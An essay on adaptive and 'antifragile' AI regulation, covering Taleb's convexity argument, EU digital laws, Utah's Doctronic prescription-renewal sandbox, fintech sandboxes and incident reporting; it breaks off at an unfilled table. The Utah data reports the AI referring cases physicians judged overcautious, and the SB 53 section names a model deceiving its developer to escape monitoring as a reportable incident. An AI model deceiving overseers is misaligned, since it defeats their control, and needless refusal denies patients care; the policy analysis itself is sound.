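# Arguments for antifragile and adaptive AI governance

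## What would it mean for AI regulation to gain from shocks?

Under adaptive AI governance, lawmakers assume that their first rules for artificial intelligence will miss something and plan to revise them as evidence comes in. Supporters argue that nobody can reliably predict what AI systems will do, so forecasting well matters less than correcting the rules quickly and well. They propose rules with built-in review dates, supervised trials of new products, mandatory reporting of failures, and oversight shared among several public bodies. The most ambitious version aims for "antifragile" rules, which improve as a result of failures. The term comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk. Critics respond that learning from failure doesn't help if a single failure could cause irreparable harm.

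The history of the European Union's AI Act shows why prediction is a problem for regulators. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose, such as health care, education or policing, and attached stricter duties to riskier purposes. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and sorting by purpose no longer made sense, because the same model could help with a diagnosis, write a poem or produce software. The European Parliament added a chapter for general-purpose models, with duties that depend on computing thresholds. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, in *Adaptive Regulation* (2026), thinks this fix worked only because the Act had not yet become law.

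### Fragile, robust, antifragile

Taleb classifies things by how variation affects them. A porcelain cup is fragile because knocks can only harm it. A stone is robust because knocks make no difference to it. An antifragile thing benefits from shocks, within limits, like the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew two heads for each one cut off. Taleb distinguishes antifragility from resilience, which he defines as withstanding shocks and staying the same, in the extracts from his book *Antifragile* (2012) reproduced in Farnam Street's *A Definition of Antifragile and its Implications*. Policy writers usually define resilience more broadly, as the capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. A country that recovers from an AI failure and fixes the rule behind it is therefore resilient in the policy sense, but may not be antifragile in Taleb's.

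The mathematics underneath is a result about curves. Write X for the size of a shock and f(X) for the outcome. If f is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, then the average outcome over varied shocks is at least as good as the outcome of the average shock:

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

This is Jensen's inequality. Taleb (2012), in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, calls the difference between the two sides the convexity bias and notes that it grows with both the curvature and the volatility of the environment. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Antifragile* gives an example. Oil costs $10, and for $1 a trader buys the right, but not the obligation, to buy it at $10 next year. If the price moves by 20%, the trader makes $1 on a rise or loses $1 on a fall. If it moves by 1,000%, the trader makes $99 or still loses only $1. With even odds, the larger move raises the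 average result from zero to $49. The average oil price is $10 in both cases, and if the price stayed at exactly $10, the trader would lose the $1 fee.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator lets companies try out new AI products, and that each trial has a 10% chance of gaining 20 and otherwise loses 1. The average is 0.10 × 20 − 0.90 × 1, or +1.1 per trial. If the gain rises to 40 and the loss stays capped at 1, the average rises to +3.1. But if the gain is 20 and one trial in a hundred loses 1,000 instead of 1, the average falls to −8.89. At those odds, any rare loss above 111 makes the average negative. A regulator who watched fifty such trials would have about a 60% chance of seeing no large loss, and would then probably conclude that the policy was working.

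Taleb writes that trial and error works only if the gains are large and the errors small, since errors also bring down planes and buildings. Given that asymmetry, he thinks knowledge matters much less than people suppose. Taleb (2013), in *Trial With Small Error*, describes a computer simulation that compares somebody who knows where he is going but has no convexity in his payoffs with somebody who has convexity but no idea where he is going. Such a simulation shows what follows if losses are small, but it cannot establish whether they are small in a given field of technology.

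Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, propose a way to measure fragility. They pick a reference point and write s⁻ for the average amount by which outcomes fall short of it. They then pick a much worse level, K, and write ξ for the part of that shortfall that comes from outcomes below K. Fragility is ∂ξ/∂s⁻, the rate at which extreme losses grow as the overall downside widens. This approach is practical because it doesn't require knowing the odds of disaster. It is enough to check whether harm grows faster than the stress that causes it, as it does for a cup that survives a thousand light taps but shatters at one blow a thousand times as hard.

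Their definition of antifragility requires both exposure to extreme gains and no fragility on the side of losses, so it is not quite the mirror image of fragility. They class a payoff with very large gains and very large losses as fragile. If advanced AI could bring both enormous benefits and enormous harm, exposure to it is fragile by this definition, however large the benefits.

### Whose failures?

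A system can gain from shocks that destroy some of its parts. Taleb's standard example is the restaurant trade, which stays good because bad restaurants close and the rest learn from them. Law & Liberty's *Making Financial Regulation AntiFragile*, a review of his book, applies the idea to banks, arguing that the system as a whole may fail less often if regulators let more individual banks fail. The reviewer objects to the Basel II capital rules because they push banks towards similar balance sheets, so an error in the rules affects every bank. He notes that Taleb never worked out a model of antifragile financial regulation.

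The restaurant story depends on failures staying separate, so that one kitchen's bad fish does not poison the customers next door. Failures in AI products may not stay separate. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that many products are built on the same foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many uses), so a defect or a successful attack can affect many of them at once. Shutting down one product would then do little to contain the fault.

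A regulatory system can also gain from failures that harm people who neither chose the risk nor stood to profit from it. A patient sent home by a faulty triage system is in this position, unlike a restaurateur who goes bankrupt, and the better rule that follows will protect other patients. Taleb acknowledges that the system often needs the "sacrifices of some units". Evolution is perhaps the purest example of gain through failure, and Astral Codex Ten's reviewer points out that the animals in it very often die. Even with an average of +1.1 per trial, companies could collect all the 20s while the public absorbs all the losses. A policy that relies on small failures therefore needs rules on consent and compensation as well as a way to learn from those failures.

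The same reviewer asks whether options, evolution and exercise, three of Taleb's favourite examples, have anything in common. The question matters for regulation because the three work differently. An option pays off because its holder can discard a bad result, evolution works by replacing the unfit, and a muscle grows after strain without anybody deciding that it should. Legislatures can repeal a bad rule, though seldom quickly. Countries with different rules might resemble an evolving population if they copied the rules that worked. But no automatic process strengthens an agency after a scandal as lifting strengthens a muscle. Advocates of antifragile regulation ought to say which of these mechanisms they are relying on.

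### Trial without error

The policy argument is older than Taleb's term "antifragile". In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means building up the general means to cope with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought anticipation had a place where people understand a danger well, but that elsewhere it wastes resources on wrong guesses.

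He criticized what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they can show that it will do no harm. He argued that often only the trial can produce the knowledge required in advance. He also argued that the rule fails its own standard of doing no harm, because existing hazards keep hurting people while others wait for permission to use new methods that might reduce them.

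Adam Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, applies Wildavsky's ideas to artificial intelligence. He wants AI development to be allowed by default, with courts, product recalls and consumer law dealing with harm afterwards. He argues that precautionary rules can miss real problems as well as target imaginary ones, since some faults in an algorithm appear only in use. He adds that regulators rarely revisit their rules. A 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte found that US authorities had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once.

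Thierer does keep an exception. Strict precaution is right, he says, for harms that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he puts autonomous weapons and perhaps some police profiling there. So the quarrel with his critics is mostly about who must show that a system belongs in the exception. Thierer asks the critics to prove the risk by weighing costs against benefits. Taleb, who shares his enthusiasm for tinkering, holds that the odds of rare events cannot be computed at all. If Taleb is right, critics could not meet Thierer's standard of proof for exactly the kind of harm that his exception exists to catch. (Taleb himself later defended a precautionary principle for such cases.)

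The learner in Thierer's account is mainly the developer, who fixes the product. Whether the regulator learns anything is a separate question.

### From antifragile to adaptive

That second question belongs to adaptive regulation, meaning regulation designed from the start to be revised as evidence comes in. Writers on AI policy seem to prefer this term to Taleb's "antifragile". Schrepel argues for adaptive rules and cites Taleb in a footnote on the robustness of broad principles. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who write on law and technology, also favour rules that can adapt.

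Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, apply Taleb's term "antifragile" to technical safety rather than regulation. Their "robustness gap" is the value that developers lose by following the plan that looks best in their model instead of the plan that would be best in reality. Developers run stress tests, discover new attacks, correct the model and test again. Jin and Lee call the system antifragile if the gap, averaged over time, shrinks, and fragile if it grows. They also give a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some distorted model makes a catastrophic plan look best. The theorem shows that such failures are possible. Their larger claim, that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems, relies on the record of attacks that researchers thought impractical until somebody carried them out.

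This definition is looser than Taleb's. Any competent learner can show a shrinking average, while Taleb requires that greater variation bring greater gain. An average can also shrink after a disaster, since one enormous loss in the first period followed by small ones would meet the definition. To address this, Jin and Lee advise keeping ordinary robustness as a safety net and confining stress tests to simulations or small settings where failures are recoverable. They say it remains an open problem how to shrink the gap reliably when serious failures are rare.

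Kolt and colleagues base their case for adaptive rules on complexity theory, the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce effects that nobody can predict from the parts alone. They want regulators to keep collecting information and revise rules in response. But the same theory also leads them to favor early action. Where harm spreads from system to system, they argue, the harm from delay multiplies while the burdens of early action usually only add up, as with border closures at the start of a pandemic. A regulator might therefore tighten a safety standard based on interim test results instead of waiting for the full study. Schrepel, who also builds on complexity theory, emphasizes revising rules after the fact. He accepts that some problems call for action in advance and argues only that anticipation is not enough.

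To see how resilient, adaptive and antifragile regulation differ, suppose a hiring tool is found to reject qualified disabled applicants. In a resilient system, employers withdraw the tool, the applicants get redress and hiring continues. Adaptive regulation adds a procedure through which the case can lead to a new testing rule. Calling the system antifragile would require showing that the new rule later prevents more harm than the first failure caused, and that no failure of this kind could be large enough to outweigh that benefit.

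### Eight European laws

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) examined how adaptive existing law is by assessing eight EU digital acts from 2022 to 2024 against fourteen criteria. The acts were the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Data Act, the Data Governance Act, the Chips Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The criteria cover what regulators must monitor, what prompts a revision, how much of the law a revision can change and by what procedure, and whether any institution is responsible for learning.

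About 75% of the eight acts require some form of data collection on their effects. Only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Two acts call for machine-readable reports. In all eight, only the European Commission may start a revision, and national authorities can at most advise. Review cycles typically last three or five years, and six acts soften the duty to review with phrases such as "where appropriate".

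The EU's AI Act is more adaptive than most laws. The Commission must review its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year and its governance provisions every four years, and an advisory board of member states can recommend amendments. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), citing Schrepel, places the Act among the potentially most adaptive of the EU's digital laws and points to its codes of practice, regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing. But if the technology advances suddenly, the Act only allows the Commission to propose a revision and doesn't require it to.

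These results reflect one scholar's reading of legal texts, and they cannot show that an act with more adaptive features ends up with better rules. In a longer 2026 article, Schrepel first says that a large majority of the acts include monitoring duties, and later that most lack systematic data collection. Both statements can be true only if much of the required monitoring is patchy, in which case the 75% figure for data collection makes the acts look more adaptive than they are.

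### Better rules, or only faster ones?

Schrepel proposes four design principles. The first is modular law, which keeps core definitions and fundamental rights in primary legislation and moves technical thresholds and procedures into instruments that the Commission can change quickly. This would help with a computing threshold that had fallen behind the technology. It would have helped less in 2022, when ChatGPT upset the organising idea of the draft AI Act, because a modular law keeps its organising idea in primary legislation. Schrepel would allow changes there too, but under stricter safeguards that would make them much slower.

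Schrepel uses "distributed sensing" to mean a steady flow of machine-readable data from companies to regulators, in place of yearly reports in prose. Regulators would notice changes sooner, but they would not necessarily know what the changes meant. If reported failures of medical chatbots double, the chatbots may have become worse, twice as many people may be using them, or companies may be reporting failures more honestly. He acknowledges that no monitoring can detect products that a rule kept off the market, because they leave no trace in the data.

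His third proposal would end the Commission's monopoly on starting revisions. Member states with at least 35% of the EU's population could petition for a review. Preset indicators, such as the frequency of harmful incidents or costs above forecast, would trigger one automatically, and an emergency procedure would cover unexpected events. Kolt and colleagues are warier of fixed indicators and think open-ended standards may work better, since nobody can list every relevant contingency beforehand. Either way, a trigger only starts a review, and the quality of the outcome depends on what the reviewers know and want.

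Examples of fast regulatory change without learning are easy to find. The October 2023 US executive order on AI was highly adaptable because agencies had wide discretion under it and any president could amend or revoke it. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, after a change of government rather than a scheduled review of its results.

The last principle, institutional memory, comes closest to a mechanism for improvement. Each law would have an expert body that publicly logs every change, with the evidence and reasons for it. In Schrepel's example for the Digital Markets Act, this body would also check each year whether the obligations have their intended effect. A coordinating board would review all the laws together every three years. Scheduled reviews would have to end in either a proposed change or stated reasons for keeping the rule as it is. With these records, outsiders could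 distinguish regulatory learning from a shift in the political mood. Regulatory learning here means a change in rules, guidance or enforcement that outsiders can trace to evidence from trials, monitoring or incidents. Schrepel cites a warning by the policy scholars Zaki and Radaelli that long review cycles make learning and political shifts easy to confuse.

Even this falls short of trial and error as Taleb describes it. His example is a cook who adds a spice to the hummus, tastes it, and keeps the change only if the dish has improved. To do the same, a regulator would need a measure of success chosen before the rule changed, a comparison with firms or places still under the old rule, and an easy way to restore it. Taleb also holds that five one-year options in a row are worth far more than a single five-year option, which is an argument for short-lived rules that lapse unless renewed. Schrepel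 wants rules that can loosen as well as tighten, and he suggests comparing jurisdictions to estimate how much innovation the rules have prevented. But a review under his scheme could still produce a new rule that nobody tests against the old one.

Frequent revision burdens companies, especially small firms without legal departments. Schrepel answers that obsolete rules do harm too, and that companies can plan for change if they know in advance when reviews will happen and what will trigger them. This answer is reasonable for scheduled reviews but weaker for emergency ones.

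The larger difficulty is that all four principles concern what regulators gain from experience, and none limits how much harm a failure can do before regulators revise the rule. In the trial above, a regulator that learned enough to double every gain from 20 to 40 would still lose 6.89 per trial on average, as long as the one-in-a-hundred loss of 1,000 remained possible. Regulators have to cap losses another way, either by limiting the size of the trial, as in a regulatory sandbox, or by imposing restrictions before anything has gone wrong.

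## Do regulatory sandboxes teach regulators anything?

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under supervision for a limited time, and the regulator often relaxes some legal requirements. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2015, and more than 50 countries have followed, mainly to encourage new financial services. Keeping the trial small limits the harm it can do, and supporters also expect the trial to give regulators evidence for better rules. These aims partly conflict, because a trial small enough to be safe may produce too little evidence to improve the rules.

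### From application to exit

Utah has published the contract for one of its AI sandbox trials, along with much of the argument about it. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended 2026), an applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, a plan for monitoring risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement. It must also keep the trial's scale and length in proportion to those risks. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assesses the application and may consult outside experts.

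If the office accepts, it signs an agreement with the company and the agency that normally enforces the rules. The agreement lists the rules that the agency will relax, and all other laws still apply. It must also limit the scope of the trial, for example by number of users or by area, and set out safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reporting duties. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, for a maximum of three years.

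Before 30 November each year, the office must report to a legislative committee on what the trials found and which laws it recommends. The Act does not require the committee to respond or to give the reasons that Schrepel's scheme would require.

### An AI that renews prescriptions

Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, signed an agreement with Utah in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Normally only a licensed professional may authorize a renewal. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (the signed version kept this title), the state's licensing division does not enforce that rule against Doctronic's AI or against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. The company is also excused from the usual telehealth duty to keep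 a medical record and make it available to the patient. Laws on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure still apply, and patients keep their right to sue.

A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system checks a prescription-data network for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician. It may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances, but its list of about 190 drugs includes blood thinners, antidepressants and heart medicines.

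Physician review loosens in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Two later accounts differ from this plan: Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the thresholds apply separately to each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample. The office can amend the plan in writing, so the stages may have changed since the signing.

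The agreement lists many things to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Under the agreement, only the number of patients determines when the trial moves to its next stage. State officials later said that Doctronic must first show "consistent safety", but they didn't give a number for that either.

Even a perfect first stage would reveal little about uncommon errors. Suppose the AI makes a seriously harmful decision for one patient in 1,000. The chance that the first 250 cases contain no such decision is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. The chance that all 1,250 cases physicians review in full contain none is still 29%, and reviewers might not recognize a harmful decision if one did occur.

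### The five-month figures

Utah published its first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who found this appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%. These percentages came without case counts, but they imply the following split per 100 cases.

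| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72 cases) | about 66 | about 6, wanting more information |
| Pass to a physician (28 cases) | about 19 | about 9, calling the AI overcautious |

The six cases in which the AI would have renewed and the physician would have waited matter most for safety. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed such cases, and that at least one of the two reviewers approved the AI's recommendation 97% of the time. Doctronic's public claim of 97% agreement with doctors appears to come from this figure. But counting a renewal as appropriate when either physician approves can only raise the figure. Because the second physician reviewed only disagreements, an error that the first reviewer missed still counted as a success.

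The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the reviewer probably wouldn't learn of it either. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, 2026) notes that public documents do not show that the system can access a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes.

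In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published counts from data that Doctronic had given the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. These numbers cover a longer period than the state's percentages and may count different things, so the 72% is not a share of the 2,317 requests. Among the renewals that physicians had reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. A rate can't be calculated without the number of renewals reviewed. A disagreement also doesn't mean that a patient was harmed, and Doctronic reports no adverse events.

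### The Medical Licensing Board objects

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because doses need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions appear. Patients who keep refilling without one, it warned, may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state's figures lend this some support. Physicians held back on 9% of the AI's recommendations because they wanted to know more.

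In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic had described the pilot as an opportunity for the state medical board to learn and had promised to share results with it. Leaving the board out of the planning wasted part of that opportunity.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the data with them.

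The point about physician approval is a good answer for the first stage, but it no longer applies in the second, which the pilot exists to test. The American College of Physicians acknowledged in June that physicians were still reviewing the AI's decisions, but objected to any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. The consumer group Public Citizen also backed the board in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026).

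The protest seems to have changed how the state runs the trial. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the program. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since set up a joint working group with the board and begun an independent review, for which ten clinicians have volunteered. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. The board based its objection on clinical experience and raised it before the state had released any results.

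### Has any rule changed?

Utah has not yet changed its prescribing rules as a result of the pilot. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation on clinical AI that the office posted on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 session. Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, so checking a sample or checking afterwards wouldn't count.

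By that standard, the second and third stages of the Doctronic pilot involve no meaningful review. Systems without such review could operate only inside the sandbox. Anyone who controls one could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider, and no sandbox agreement could waive that liability.

These provisions address several complaints about the pilot, and the office may well have had the pilot in mind. But Nonalgorithmic does not cite a finding from the pilot as the reason for any of them. The bill would count as regulatory learning only if the office published the evidence behind each provision and legislators passed the bill. In Utah's defense, a year is a short time to run a pilot and change a law.

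The 2026 amendments changed the sandbox law to permit a second extension, whereas Doctronic's agreement allows only one. This change allows longer trials but does not alter the rules on prescribing.

Utah has been adding AI trials before its first, with Doctronic, has produced firm results. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the state approved three more pilots in October, including one for initial prescriptions of acne treatments. Around the Doctronic trial's third month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, since most measures of benefit belonged to later stages. The trial's first 12 months ended in October. Its final report is due 30 days after the agreement ends, so an extension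 would delay the report by up to a year.

### What the UK studies measured

Financial sandboxes are older, and researchers have had more data on them. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli and colleagues (2020) collected data on the capital that UK financial technology firms raised between 2014 and 2019. Because firms entered the UK sandbox at different dates, the researchers could compare their funding before and after entry with funding at similar firms that had not joined. A general investment boom should not distort this comparison, since it would have lifted both groups. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. They also survived at higher rates and patented more.

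Staggered dates do not rule out selection bias, because the regulator chooses who enters. If it picks firms that were about to do well anyway, their success will look like an effect of the sandbox. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, who also studied UK firms, found signs of such selection and no significant gain in the firms' momentum afterwards.

Both studies measure firms' success rather than regulatory learning. Some of Cornelli and colleagues' results suggest that much of the teaching was done by regulators, for firms. Chief executives with a background in financial law gained less from entry, which fits the idea that case officers were explaining the rules to newcomers. Entry also brought in more first-time and foreign investors, who may have been reassured by the regulator's acceptance of a firm. (Utah's agreement forbids Doctronic to mention it in advertising without permission, perhaps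 for this reason.) A regulator could help firms in this way for years without changing any rules.

A study of regulatory learning might count the rules that regulators changed after sandbox trials and check whether their published reasons cite evidence from those trials. It would also need a comparison with regulators that had no sandbox, since those regulators revise rules too.

### Who gets into a sandbox

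Ganesh, Guridi and Moraes used public documents to compare 16 AI-relevant sandboxes across 13 jurisdictions (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026). All 16 programs list regulatory learning as a goal, and 13 list benefit to society as an admission criterion. Yet businesses are the largest group in every program that has published its participant list, even where other organizations may apply. No program explicitly admits individuals or informal groups.

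This narrows what regulators can learn. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance and told Utah that its network included more than 100 physicians in the state. A volunteer group that builds a free prescription assistant on a downloadable model would have neither, so a rule based on Doctronic's record might be much too lax for it. A hospital that adapts a model for its own wards would raise different questions. The three researchers argue that generative AI makes the gap more serious because people can now build capable systems without a company behind them.

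Sandboxes are also voluntary, and a company that expects to do badly under scrutiny has a good reason to stay away. Failure rates among participants may therefore understate those in the wider market. Ganesh and her co-authors suggest selecting applicants by the features of their projects and helping less experienced applicants meet their governance duties. That would widen the range of participants but do little to attract companies that want to avoid scrutiny.

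### Europe's sandbox duty

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or shared with other states. Amendments in 2026 moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Article 58 leaves the detailed arrangements to the Commission and makes entry free for small companies, apart from exceptional costs.

Utah's agreement suspends enforcement of a licensing rule, while a European sandbox mainly helps a company comply with the Act before it sells its product. Participants remain liable for damage to third parties, but they face no administrative fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The authority can stop the testing if it finds significant risks that nobody can effectively reduce. At the end, it writes an exit report on the results and lessons, which the company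 may use as evidence of compliance.

National authorities must also publish yearly reports on their sandboxes, covering incidents, lessons and, where relevant, possible revisions of the Act. This gives findings a formal route towards new law, but a slow one, because only the Commission can propose revisions. The Council's December 2026 recommendation on sandboxes doesn't speed this up, since Council recommendations are not binding.

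### Trial or exemption?

In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that obstruct their AI products. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Applicants would have to explain how they would limit risks to health, safety and consumers, and Congress would receive regular reports on the waivers. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

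Cruz argues that outdated federal rules hold back new products and that developers need room to test them. Omaar makes a similar case for Utah's program in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*. She points out that avoiding AI does not make health care safe, and thinks a sandbox can give patients useful tools while keeping clinical risk low. Critics of the SANDBOX Act, including Public Citizen, regard it as deregulation. The length of the waivers supports their view. After a company has operated for ten years without a rule, its customers and investors depend on the rule's absence, and officials would find it hard to restore the rule whatever the evidence showed.

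A related worry is capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Utah's office has two jobs that can conflict. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* presents the sandbox as a way to "clear regulatory hurdles" and support companies, but the office must also judge whether those hurdles protect anybody. In its pilot, Doctronic wrote the safety protocol, employed the reviewers and supplied the monthly data.

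The office has also acted in ways that a captured regulator probably would not. It published results that included the disagreements, sought outside reviewers and drafted a bill that would expose companies like Doctronic to malpractice claims. Outsiders would still find its conclusions easier to trust if independent clinicians had reviewed cases from the start, and if the agreement had set in advance the error rate at which the trial must stop.

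## Do reported AI failures lead to better rules?

Sandboxes cover companies that volunteer, and most AI failures happen elsewhere. To learn about those failures, regulators need incident reporting, in which developers, deployers or users tell an authority about harms and failures. Some reporting systems also collect near misses, failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. A near miss is the closest thing in regulation to the small error that does little harm, which Taleb's trial and error depends on.

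Suppose a hospital's triage software sends home a patient with a blood infection, and she comes back just in time. For her case to lead to a better rule, it has to meet the legal definition of an incident, and somebody must have a duty to report it by a deadline. The person who reports it needs protection from punishment. An analyst then has to compare it with other reports, and an authority needs the power to change the rule.

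A single missing step can keep an AI failure from leading to better rules. If the definition of a reportable incident covers only deaths, nobody reports a case in which the patient survived. Without a deadline, reports can be delayed indefinitely. Without protection for reporting, staff may attribute the mistake to a clerical error. If nobody compares reports, ten hospitals can each see one odd case and miss the pattern. And if no authority can act, the software may stay in use even after analysts have identified the pattern.

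### How pilots came to report near misses

People in American aviation discovered several of these gaps within two years. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call, and the company shared the lesson only with its own staff. In December, TWA Flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the United incident as a forerunner of the TWA crash.

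The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting program in 1975. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the program received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union objected to sending reports to the FAA because the agency also punishes pilots. So in April 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding.

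If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This immunity applies only if the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years, and it doesn't cover accidents, crimes or cases that show incompetence. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes.

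NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 106,087 reports in 2023, bringing its total since the program began to 2,068,784. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA groups reports of the same event, removes names and destroys the originals. By the end of 2023, it had sent 7,436 safety alerts to organizations that could fix the problem, about one for every 278 reports.

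One alert in 2023 concerned pavement at Los Angeles airport that pilots could mistake for an active taxiway. The airport replied that the markings met the standard but might be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to repaint the warning "X" larger and closer to the runway, but the standard didn't change. The other two successes in NASA's briefing are a chart correction and better instructions from ramp controllers. NASA chose these examples itself. It has no direct authority to correct anything, so the system works only if the FAA and airports respond.

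Few of these conditions hold for AI. Its developers have no licence that a regulator could promise not to suspend, and they may fear lawsuits most, which the FAA's immunity doesn't prevent. Pilots have a personal stake in fixing problems because they are on board when something goes wrong, but a developer's staff may never meet the people their model harms. AI also lacks an agreed vocabulary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

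### The case made in California

In June 2025, a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that governments collect reports of harmful events involving AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), gave four reasons. Regulators could discover harms that nobody had thought to list in advance. Companies that saw a pattern might fix the problem before it became expensive. Government and industry would share information faster. The cost would be modest, since a company has to report only when a harmful event occurs.

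The first reason is the strongest, but it conflicts with Bommasani and colleagues' advice to start with a narrow definition of what to report. They recommend this because broad definitions have left other agencies with too many useless reports, but a narrow one will miss the harms that nobody thought of. To address this, they propose reviewing the reports regularly and widening the definition, and combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. They also want agencies with expertise in the affected field to see the reports and use their existing powers.

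California followed the first half of this advice in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 with a narrow definition of an incident and a channel for the public to report one. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. But those updates concern which models and developers the law covers, and the Act does not schedule a review of what counts as an incident.

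### Three reporting duties

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Three of its four definitions of a "critical safety incident" require that harm has already occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

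According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

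Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects disabled applicants could therefore trigger a report in the EU but not in California.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
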